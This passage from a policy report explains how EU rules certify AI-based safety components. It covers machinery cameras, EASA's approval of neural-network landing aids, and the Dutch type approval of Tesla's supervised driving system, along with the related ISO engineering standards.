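The amendment's preamble gives some support to this view, stating that the AI Act covers risks specific to AI and complements product laws "without duplicating them". If that is right, the overlap that the preamble cites as a reason for moving machinery should have been fairly small.

The move seems reasonable for machines because the replacement requirements have a fixed deadline. Its value depends on how the Commission writes them. If it copies the AI Act almost word for word, the two sets of rules will stay similar, but engineers will still not know how an "appropriate level of accuracy" relates to SIL 2. Requirements that explained this would be more useful, even if they differed from those for lifts.

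### What the camera's maker can have certified in December 2026

The maker can have the conventional parts assessed under IEC 61508 or IEC 62061, including the camera's processor hardware, the stop circuit and any laser scanner. If the scanner alone can keep people safe, an assessor can confirm SIL 2 for the stop function without judging the network's accuracy. This is the easiest route, but the robot will still stop for pallets as well as people.

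If the network itself decides when to stop the robot, the maker can ask an assessor to examine it and accept the maker's reasons for departing from IEC 61508's advice. No harmonised standard specifies what evidence is sufficient, so another assessor might reach a different conclusion. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the company would not settle whether the evidence is sufficient.

The manufacturer can still use a type-examination certificate issued under the old Machinery Directive for the legal assessment until the certificate expires. According to the European Commission, the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it under the Regulation. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both, without repeating the whole examination.

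No one can yet certify that a robot safety camera that uses a neural network to detect people meets the AI requirements due by August 2028, because the European Commission has not adopted them. The camera's maker can prepare by recording where the training images came from, how often the network misses people in different lighting, clothing and postures, and which version of the network runs on each robot.

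The maker of a robot system with a frozen network faces a harder choice, because it may be allowed to assess the system itself. Paying for a notified body would probably be safer, because if an authority later decides that frozen networks are self-evolving, every robot the maker assessed itself will have gone through the wrong procedure.

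## Approving neural networks for aircraft

EASA writes the technical specifications for airliners, checks the design and issues the certificate, whereas the maker of a robot's safety camera either assesses it alone or hires a notified body. EASA was studying how to certify neural networks before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but its rules on AI were still drafts in December 2026, as was the industry standard that engineers would use alongside them.

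### What DO-178C requires of software

EASA approves software as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment, not on its own. Early in a project, the company and EASA agree on the requirements that apply and on how the company will show that the design meets them. EASA then plans closer checks if the design is new or complex, if a mistake could have serious consequences, or if the company has little experience.

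For software, companies normally follow DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. A company may propose another method but must convince EASA that it is equally good. The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the worst effect a software error could have.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
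|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every statement and decision, with each condition shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum |

Suppose a conventional landing aid must warn the pilot when the aircraft is too far to one side of the runway. Engineers break this down into detailed requirements, such as how often the software compares the aircraft's position with the limit. They then write code and tests for each requirement and trace the links between them in both directions. This helps them find missing functions, as well as code that matches no requirement and may do something nobody intended.

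Now suppose the landing aid uses a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. Its code consists mostly of a few loops that multiply and add numbers. Engineers can trace these loops to a requirement to run the network, and can easily test them. But what the network recognises depends on perhaps millions of parameters set during training, and engineers can't trace one parameter's value of 0.37, rather than 0.41, to any requirement. In a September paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that such behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements.

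Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help either. The same loops run for every image, so a single photograph of an empty field can exercise nearly all the code. The network could therefore pass even the level A measure without a test on a picture of a runway.

### A network that finds runways

EASA worked on this problem with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing AI for aircraft. They published their first study in March 2020. Its main example was a landing aid in which a network estimates how likely it is that an image contains a runway and where the runway's four corners are. Conventional software then combines the results from successive images.

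Locating a runway's corners is easier to certify than many other tasks because it has a correct answer. Surveyors have measured where the corners are, so engineers can calculate the network's error. They could not do this for a network that only advised the pilot whether to continue the approach.

A second, ten-month project ended in May 2021. EASA says the project was meant to cover topics left out of the first study, develop the assurance method further and discuss other aspects of trustworthy AI. Six of the report's 13 authors worked for EASA, so the agency gained first-hand experience of the engineering rather than only reviewing a company's proposal.

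According to Aviation Today (2021), the first study established that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics is technically feasible. Daedalean had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Daedalean also describes a later joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that included flight tests of the company's landing system and led to a 140-page report in 2022. One goal was to evaluate whether the European development process could satisfy the FAA's aims.

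### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side from testing small pieces to testing the whole. The two studies added a second V for learning, which makes a W:

1. Specify what the network must do and in which conditions.
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Choose the type of network, the training method and the performance measures.
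4. Train the network.
5. Verify the trained network on data it has not seen.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Verify the converted network on that computer.
8. Check the data and the learning process again, independently.
9. Verify that the result meets the original requirements.

The network can change between the tests in steps 5 and 7. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers on powerful processors and then round the parameters to eight bits so that the network fits on a smaller computer. Rounding could shift the network's estimate of a runway corner by a few pixels. The results from step 5 therefore count as evidence about the aircraft only if the engineers show that the conversion has not made the network worse.

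The computer hardware is another difficulty. An appendix to EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) analyses whether graphics processors, which run neural networks quickly, could meet EASA's guidance on electronic hardware and multi-core processors, and identifies several challenges. The partners first withheld this analysis as confidential, then published it in January 2024.

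AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) reported that the partners had investigated every step of the W by the end of the second project, and presented this as making the first certifications possible. A company still has to carry out each step for a particular product and convince EASA that the evidence is good enough.

### What the data have to cover

In the W-shaped process, data partly replace detailed requirements. Engineers can trace each condition in the operational design domain to the images that represent it, although they cannot trace a parameter to a requirement.

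The number of combinations grows quickly. Four times of day, five kinds of weather, six runway surfaces, ten distances and five sideways positions make 6,000 combinations. At 100 images for each, the developers need 600,000 images, not counting those needed to cover other conditions, such as dirt on the lens or a runway partly under construction.

The data must be complete, meaning that every relevant condition appears, and representative, meaning that conditions appear about as often as in service. One set of images can hardly meet both requirements. If snow covers the runway in 1% of landings, a representative test set of 10,000 images contains only 100 with snow, too few to show that the network is reliable there. Developers can solve this by testing on a separate set of snow images and weighting the results by how often snow occurs when they calculate overall performance.

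The test images should also come from airports that do not appear in the training data. Otherwise the network might recognise the hangars beside a familiar runway, much as the pneumonia detector that Schweighofer and colleagues describe could recognise individual patients. This matters less if the maker seeks approval for the landing aid only at a fixed list of airports, but the approval should then name those airports.

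### How far a generalisation bound goes

The studies also looked for a mathematical argument that a network will do about as well on new images as on those already tested. Such an argument is called a generalisation bound. Let $\hat E$ be the share of $n$ test images on which the network is wrong, and $E$ the true error rate in service. If the test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in service, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

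$$E \le \hat E + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the network misplaces the runway in 100 of 10,000 test images, the measured error rate is 1%. With $\delta$ at 5%, the true rate is at most 2.2%. A more exact calculation lowers this bound to about 1.2%.

That works only for images that played no part in training. It would be more useful to have a bound based on the training images themselves, because developers have far more of them. But training selects one network out of an enormous number $N$ of possible ones, and some of those will fit the training images by luck. The simplest bound that allows for this is

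$$E \le \hat E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. With 100,000 training images, the margin is about 1,050 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but even a margin of a tenth of a percentage point would be far too wide for a function whose failure could cause a crash.

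The bound for test images has a problem too, because a camera takes many similar pictures during one approach. If 10,000 test images come from 100 approaches, they may provide little more information than 100 independent images, which would widen the margin from 1.2 to about 12 percentage points.

As with the robot's camera, errors tend to cluster in successive images, so the error rate per image does not determine how often a landing goes wrong. If low sun on a wet runway causes the errors, a 1% error rate could mean that the network is wrong throughout one approach in 100.

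The mathematics was still useful because it turned the vague aim that the network should cope with new images into conditions an assessor can check. The assessor can ask how the developers selected the test images, whether the images are independent and whether they match the conditions of use. But the bounds could not replace the evidence that tracing provides for conventional software. EASA later supervised MLEAP, a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to show that a network generalises and is robust, and that its data are sufficient.

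### EASA's levels of authority

EASA set out its plans in an AI Roadmap, whose second version dates from May 2023, and developed technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The first proposed guidance, from April 2021, drew on both Daedalean studies, according to the aviation news service AIN (2021). A later edition of the concept paper uses the landing aid as a worked example.

EASA classifies AI systems into levels by how decisions are divided between the system and people. The examples show how the landing aid would change from one level to the next.

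| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without direct contact with a user or a link to decisions | Sorts recorded runway images |
| 1 | Helps a person obtain information, analyse it or decide | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot monitors it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands the aircraft with no pilot on board |

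A Level 1 display could cause a crash if it marks a taxiway as the runway and a tired pilot believes it, so a system's level does not measure how dangerous it is. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. It warns that pilots may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough alone.

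The same principle applies to AI tools that engineers use on the ground. EASA may not need to examine a tool if someone independently checks everything it produces. But if engineers rely on its output for safety without such a check, the company should have to show that the tool is good enough.

### The proposed rules and their timetable

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. EASA says it responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should maintain the current level of safety.

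AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, but comments did not close until March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, so nobody outside the agency can tell which parts of its proposal it will change.

The general specifications are only part of what companies need. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) divides the work into four tasks: the general specifications, guidance on how to comply with them, rule changes for fields such as aircraft design, and rule changes for other fields such as aerodromes. EASA can adopt the specifications and guidance itself, but the Commission must adopt any changes to the binding rules, acting on an opinion from EASA.

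The plan scheduled the consultation on field-specific rules for early 2026, but the proposal still had not appeared in September. The planned 2027 adoption date therefore looks optimistic.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third edition of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August. These additions came too late to be included in NPA 2025-07, so a company building a pilotless aircraft has draft guidance but no proposed rules.

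### What ED-324 covers and leaves out

Engineers also need a standard that does for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. EUROCAE and the American engineering association SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The committee published a list of concerns about existing standards and then, in December 2024, a taxonomy of AI in aviation. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) states that the taxonomy is not intended to provide guidance or safety objectives. A company could use the taxonomy to describe its neural network but not to get it approved.

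The draft of ED-324 went to open consultation on 1 August 2025, with comments due by mid-September. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

ED-324 covers the development of aircraft and ground systems that contain machine learning. Its first edition applies only to networks that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and that developers freeze before approval, such as the runway network. It excludes networks that keep learning in flight, because EASA approves a particular design and two aircraft of the same type would soon contain different networks. Airlines could still send images back to the maker, which could retrain the runway network on the ground and apply for approval of the new version.

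EUROCAE lists a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on how far reinforcement learning fits ED-324. The supporting information and worked examples for ED-324 are due at the same time, so the first companies to use the standard may have to interpret it without them.

The frozen networks in the first edition can be built to give the same answer whenever they receive the same image on the same computer, although their answers to new images are still hard to predict. EUROCAE, in its description of the committee's work, calls AI fundamentally non-deterministic, unlike other avionics software. That description is misleading for these systems.

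| Document | Scope | Latest known position | Next planned step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Responses to comments outstanding in September 2026 | Decision in 2027 |
| Second EASA proposal | Rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design | Still to come in September 2026 | Adoption in 2027 |
| Later EASA proposals | Other fields, such as aerodromes | Planned | Adoption in 2028 |
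| Concept paper, third edition | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed in August 2026 | Final edition, no date given |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised learning, frozen before approval | Draft in December 2026 | Publication by 31 December 2026 |

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Because aviation law is listed in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, the maker of the landing aid needs neither a notified body nor a CE marking under the Act. Article 108 of the Act amended Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law. Under that amendment, the Commission must take into account the Act's requirements on subjects such as data, human oversight and accuracy when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components.

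The original Article 108 covered aircraft design, air traffic management and drones, but not several other parts of aviation law. In July 2026 the European Union extended the same duty to seven more articles of the basic law, which concern aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. EASA had already planned to adapt its rules for aerodromes, but the Commission must now consider the AI Act when it adopts them.

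This duty is much weaker than the one for machinery, where the Commission must add equivalent requirements by a fixed date. For aircraft, the Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it adopts rules, and the law sets no deadline. Unlike the machinery duty, the aircraft duty also leaves out quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports, although aviation has long had its own rules on all three.

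In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the transfer of machinery delays safeguards for workers until a later legal act. This objection is less serious for aircraft because EASA can refuse to approve a landing aid it considers unsafe, even if it has not finished its AI rules.

### Whether a specialised regulator is the better model

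The best reason to leave aircraft to EASA is that its engineers can judge the network and the aircraft together. The danger of a ten-metre error in locating a runway depends on the aircraft's speed, the weather, the pilot's other instruments and the time left to abort the landing. EASA's staff know these subjects and have worked through the development of a network themselves. A notified body for AI might know more about image recognition but much less about landing aircraft.

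EASA can also act before general rules exist, by setting special conditions for a particular design with a new feature that the normal specifications do not cover. The maker of the landing aid can therefore apply now and negotiate what evidence it needs. The provider of a stadium face identification system has no such option if no notified body has the right designation by December 2027. However, negotiating case by case is expensive, and a small company cannot easily predict the result from what EASA agreed with someone else.

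Regulators with specialised knowledge can still make bad decisions. American and European regulators both approved the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A conventional software function that relied on a single sensor played a central part in both crashes. Working closely with industry can also make a regulator less critical. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026), the group involved in EASA's rulemaking included Amazon, Boeing and Thales as well as the FAA. EASA needs their expertise, but it should publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting their comments.

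EASA has also been slow. At least seven years will have passed between the first Daedalean study and the first general specifications, and rules for some fields are not due until 2028. The delay has made flying less safe if a landing aid could have prevented accidents in the meantime. Still, the AI Act's requirements for products will not apply until August 2028, so regulating aircraft under the Act's general system would hardly have been faster.

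The narrow scope of the proposed rules and ED-324 is a more serious problem. They suit a network that recognises something, stays fixed and assists a pilot. Companies are already working on systems that go beyond this, and large language models were still a research topic at EASA's conference in September 2026.

The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), an article by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, raises the question of what authority an air taxi without a pilot has to change its route in flight, and who is responsible if people are harmed. Better test data cannot answer this, and someone must decide it beforehand. EASA can certify that the vehicle calculates a safe route. But whether the vehicle may put people on the ground at slightly more risk to save its passengers is also a political decision, and lawmakers should not leave it to EASA's engineers alone.

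## Type approval of automated driving

Carmakers, like aircraft makers, need a public authority's approval before they can sell a new design. For cars, each member state has its own approval authority instead of a single European agency. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) makes an ordinary approval from one of these authorities valid in all 27 countries. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates in a wide range of conditions while the driver watches. Existing rules did not allow such a system, so the approval covered only the Netherlands at first. By early December the EU had not decided whether to extend it to every member state.

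### How one approval covers the whole EU

The manufacturer chooses one authority and applies for approval of a type, a design that many cars share. The authority, or a test organisation it has designated, checks sample vehicles against many EU and UN regulations on subjects such as brakes, lights and crash protection. If they pass, the manufacturer declares for each car it builds that the car matches the approved type, and the other member states must register it without testing it again. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards.

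Approving a type of car by testing a sample works well for brakes, because two cars of the same type stop in about the same distance. Driving software has to deal with far more situations than a test track can reproduce, and updates can change it after approval. UN Regulation 156 therefore requires manufacturers to have an audited process for software updates and to involve the approval authority if an update affects something it approved.

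The rules for the driving itself depend on who has to watch the road.

| Rules | What they cover | Who watches the road | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | The driver, all the time | In force since 2024, with further amendments under way |
| UN Regulation 157 | Lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, up to 130 km/h | The system, until it asks the driver to take over | In force since 2021, at higher speeds since 2023 |
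| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in a defined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking | The system | In force since 2022 |
| UN global rules | Automated driving in general | The system | Due for a vote in June 2026, too late for approvals in 2026 |

Regulation 2022/1426 originally allowed type approval only for small series, up to 1,500 cars of a type per year. It leaves member states free to decide where automated vehicles may operate. A company with EU approval for a driverless shuttle may still need national permission to run it between a railway station and a hospital.

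The UN drafted its global rules as two parallel texts, one for countries with type approval and one that countries with self-certification can also use. Neither text is limited to motorways or fixed routes. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after adoption, so even if the June vote went as planned, no authority could issue an approval under this one before about January 2027.

For vehicles, as for aircraft, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components, but it has no deadline for adopting them.

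### What the authority examines

For the driverless shuttle, the authority first audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, controls its suppliers, manages changes and learns from incidents. It then examines the safety case, in which the manufacturer must define the operational design domain, including the route, maximum speed and weather, and argue that the remaining risk within it is acceptable.

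The authority also tests the shuttle on a track and on public roads, for instance by having a dummy step out from between parked cars. For situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, the manufacturer can use a validated simulator. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the shuttles in service and report to the authority.

In a few situations the rules define success exactly. The original version of Regulation 157 requires a lane-keeping system to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in, provided the system could see it moving sideways beforehand and the time to collision is greater than

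$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

Here $v$ is the difference in speed between the two cars. While the faster car brakes at 6 m/s² to match the other car's speed, the gap shrinks by $v^2/(2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2)$. Dividing this distance by $v$ gives the first term, and the second term allows for the system's reaction time. If the other car is 30 km/h slower, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 8.7 metres. A system therefore fails if it hits a car that cuts in ten metres ahead, but the formula does not require it to avoid one that cuts in six metres ahead.

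Engineers can apply this criterion to a neural network without understanding how the network works. Companies told Kilian and colleagues that the AI Act lacked measurable requirements of this kind. But the criterion covers only one manoeuvre. For other emergencies, the benchmark in Regulation 157 is a competent and careful human driver, which leaves much more room for judgement.

Regulation 2022/1426 gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indication of the overall rate that might be acceptable at launch, though the manufacturer may propose a different measure. Demonstrating this rate by counting deaths would take about 30 million hours of operation without a death. Even 1,500 shuttles running day and night would need more than two years to reach that total, so the manufacturer has to rely mainly on other evidence.

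The manufacturer proposes the safety criteria and supplies the evidence, and the approval authority judges whether they are sufficient. Two competent authorities could reach different conclusions, and a manufacturer may be tempted to apply to the more lenient one. Regulation 2018/858, which the EU adopted after the Volkswagen diesel scandal, reduces this risk by letting the Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. These powers are easier to use when a car exceeds a measurable emissions limit than when experts disagree about a safety case.

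### Why Tesla needed an exemption

Tesla called its system Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. RDW stressed that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are available. If a driver stays inattentive, the system warns them and eventually becomes temporarily unavailable.

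The system therefore counts as driver assistance, which UN Regulation 171 covers. But it can start manoeuvres itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel, including in towns. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wrote in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that this appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to the regulation.

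RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 to approve Tesla's FSD, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. The article covers technology that is incompatible with existing rules, as the chapter *New Technologies or New Concepts* sets out. The manufacturer has to explain the incompatibility, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and present test results showing at least the same level of protection as the rules provide. The authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country, which other member states can choose to accept. The Commission needs a vote by the member states to approve the technology throughout the EU. If the Commission refuses approval, the provisional approval ends six months later.

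RDW notes that Ford had already used the Article 39 procedure for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla's system covers many more kinds of road. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's documentation addressed over 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and the exemptions.

### The evidence RDW used

Tesla opened the procedure with a letter in November 2024. A year later it publicly mentioned RDW in a message about the application. RDW replied that Tesla was expected to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, but that this schedule was not certain. RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment.

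In June, RDW described its assessment in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff spent more than 3,000 hours testing the system on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe with the system. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. According to Electrek, Tesla says its test programme included 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers.

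The explanation followed a dispute over Tesla's safety statistics. Tesla's first letter had linked to its own safety report, and the company has claimed that the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Reuters, lists several objections from independent researchers:

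- Tesla compared crashes severe enough to set off an airbag with US statistics that include milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and has less safety equipment.
- It assumed that a Tesla would replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles.

These flaws are serious, but RDW apparently did not base its decision on the affected figures. It compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that did not have it, with both groups driven in Europe, which removes the effect of older cars. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that both RDW and the Dutch infrastructure minister denied that Tesla had provided misleading data.

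RDW's comparison may still have favoured the system. If trained test drivers supervised many of the test cars, they were probably more attentive than an owner who has used the system every day for six months. The agency has not published the analysis, so nobody outside RDW can check how it dealt with this.

RDW's conclusion also became more cautious. In April it stated that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it called the system "at least as safe". The June wording is closer to Article 39, which requires only equivalent protection.

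### What the first months on the road can show

RDW made Tesla's mandatory reports monthly instead of yearly. By mid-June nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". That is only about 600 kilometres per car in two months, so the figure probably excludes distance driven with the system switched off.

The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about fatal crashes. In western Europe, roughly one person dies for every 200 million kilometres driven. At that rate, 24 million kilometres would lead to 0.12 deaths on average, with an 89% chance of none. If the system were five times as dangerous, the chance of none would still be 55%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is no worse than average would take about 600 million kilometres without a death, or over four years at the pace of those first two months. The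 1.8 million kilometres driven before approval were even weaker evidence about deaths, so RDW must have relied on its tests and on more common events, such as braking too late.

The distance also measures the driver and the system together. A system that makes frequent mistakes can have a good record as long as drivers correct them, but drivers may do so less reliably as they learn to trust it. In its letter, ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed overreliance after days, weeks and months of use, and cited a March 2026 finding by US investigators that overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes. In September a US congressman asked the American road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after 43 Tesla drivers had been filmed asleep (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

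RDW points out that European and American cars use different software, so the American crashes do not show that its approval was wrong. But European and American drivers are unlikely to differ much in how attentive they are, and RDW's safety argument depends heavily on driver monitoring. RDW should at least publish how often the monitoring misses an inattentive driver.

In late November RDW said that since April it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). If that wording is exact, this is weaker than its June statement, because RDW might know of incidents that it did not think required action.

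### How other member states changed the system

Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval by 12 June, when ETSC urged most other transport ministers to ask for evidence before doing the same (*Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”*, 2026). Regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway had expressed reservations about the system's name, its handling of speed limits and driving on ice, according to EVMagz.

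The speed setting was the most obvious problem, because its risk can be recognised without millions of kilometres of data. The version that RDW approved in April let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. On a 50 km/h street, the car could therefore drive at 75 km/h, with 2.25 times as much energy in a crash as at the limit.

According to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, Germany said it would vote for EU-wide approval if Tesla changed the system's name and reduced the margin to 10%. On 3 November RDW approved both changes at Tesla's request. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, and the margin returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. RDW concluded that the update had no negative effect on how the system works, so it did not need to amend the approval. It informed the nine other member states that had accepted the approval by then.

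Finland followed a week later. BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland* reports that the country's transport agency said accepting the system domestically did not commit Finland to supporting it in the EU vote. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands.

EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted driving system needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The responsible committee did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the Commission postponed the next one from 1 to 15 December (The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). On 4 December, Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that France would vote in favour. Italy's deputy prime minister has also expressed support.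 Together with Germany and the Netherlands, these countries have about half of the EU's population, so Tesla would still need several others. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission has also confirmed that the system needs further safety changes before EU-wide approval.

ETSC objects that the committee meets in private, although its decision could affect far more than one company. If the exemption is authorised, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the ordinary rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. The vote on Tesla's application would therefore also help decide whether hands-off driving is allowed in European towns. ETSC wants a public debate first, and notes that the United Kingdom and Japan had suggested pausing the UN's work on driver assistance.

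An exemption procedure is useful because a safer technology might otherwise have to wait years for committees to rewrite the rules. Involving other member states also helped somewhat, since it led to a lower speed margin and a less misleading name. But anyone could see those faults from the driver's seat. Finding a fault in the driver monitoring or the statistics would require the evidence, and Tesla asked for its safety file to remain confidential. RDW says it does not always give details because some information is commercially sensitive. That justifies withholding software and design documents, but hardly the error rates of a system that other road users cannot avoid.

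### Three engineering standards for one camera

The approval rules specify what a manufacturer must demonstrate, but not how engineers should develop the software. The industry mainly uses three ISO documents for that. The table applies them to a car that fails to brake for a cyclist.

| Document | What it addresses | Possible reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error corrupts the camera image |
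| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | Low sun dazzles a camera that works exactly as designed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors specific to AI | The network's training images included too few cyclists at night |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard much as they do for machinery, with the driver's chance of preventing harm as one factor. The rating determines how strict development must be, from level A to level D, the strictest. This works for faults such as a broken memory chip but does little for a camera dazzled by bright light, because nothing in the car is broken.

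ISO 21448 addresses such cases by having engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. They try to make known dangerous situations safe and to find unknown ones. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to drive itself.

The line between ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 is less clear. A network that overlooks cyclists at night also has no fault in the usual sense, so ISO 21448 applies to the resulting hazard. But ISO 21448 was not written for the whole development of an AI component and has no framework for data quality. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers data selection and checking, training, verification and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can produce faster than a full standard but which companies still have to buy.

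### How companies apply ISO/PAS 8800

*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) examines whether companies use the new specification. This master's thesis, written at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden in partnership with IBM, draws on 12 interviews with industry professionals and researchers. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld used the results to develop two guides for development teams, which they evaluated in six further interviews.

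Some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations largely lacked a formal way of following it. Problems arose throughout the development process. Interviewees said that standards fit real projects poorly, which makes verification more burdensome and leads to shortcuts. They also found standards hard to reconcile with agile development, in which teams release small changes quickly. The many combinations of hardware and software in cars add to the testing.

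Carmakers often check compliance only after the software is finished. If they find a fault in conventional code, they can rewrite the faulty part, but fixing a neural network may require them to collect new images, retrain the network and verify it again. If a network would otherwise miss cyclists at night, for example, checking for night-time images before training would save developers months. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld therefore recommend making compliance part of everyday development.

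One of their guides rates how much the specification's clauses matter at each stage, on a scale from 1 to 3. The other shows where AI tools could do some of the compliance work and where a person has to remain involved. The interviewees were open to such tools but distrusted the current ones, and insisted on human involvement because someone has to be accountable.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how many carmakers follow ISO/PAS 8800. The specification was also less than two years old, which may partly explain the low uptake. But the result agrees with what Lai and colleagues found for the AI Act.

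### Why following the standards is not enough

A machine builder that follows a cited harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. Type approval gives no such presumption to a carmaker that follows the three ISO documents. The EU and UN regulations set the binding requirements, and the authority must be satisfied that the vehicle meets them. A carmaker can use its work under ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence in the safety case, but the authority may still find the training data inadequate.

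The approval authority's discretion has advantages for learned software. The authority does not have to accept a neural network just because its developers followed the right procedure, and it can ask for more tests if the results look weak. However, the carmaker cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and an authority with little AI expertise may not know what to ask for.

Regulation 157 refers to ISO 26262 and an early version of ISO 21448, mainly to describe what assessors should be competent in. The regulation's original text is four years older than ISO/PAS 8800, so an assessor could fit that description without having examined a neural network's training data.

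## General-purpose AI models and the code of practice

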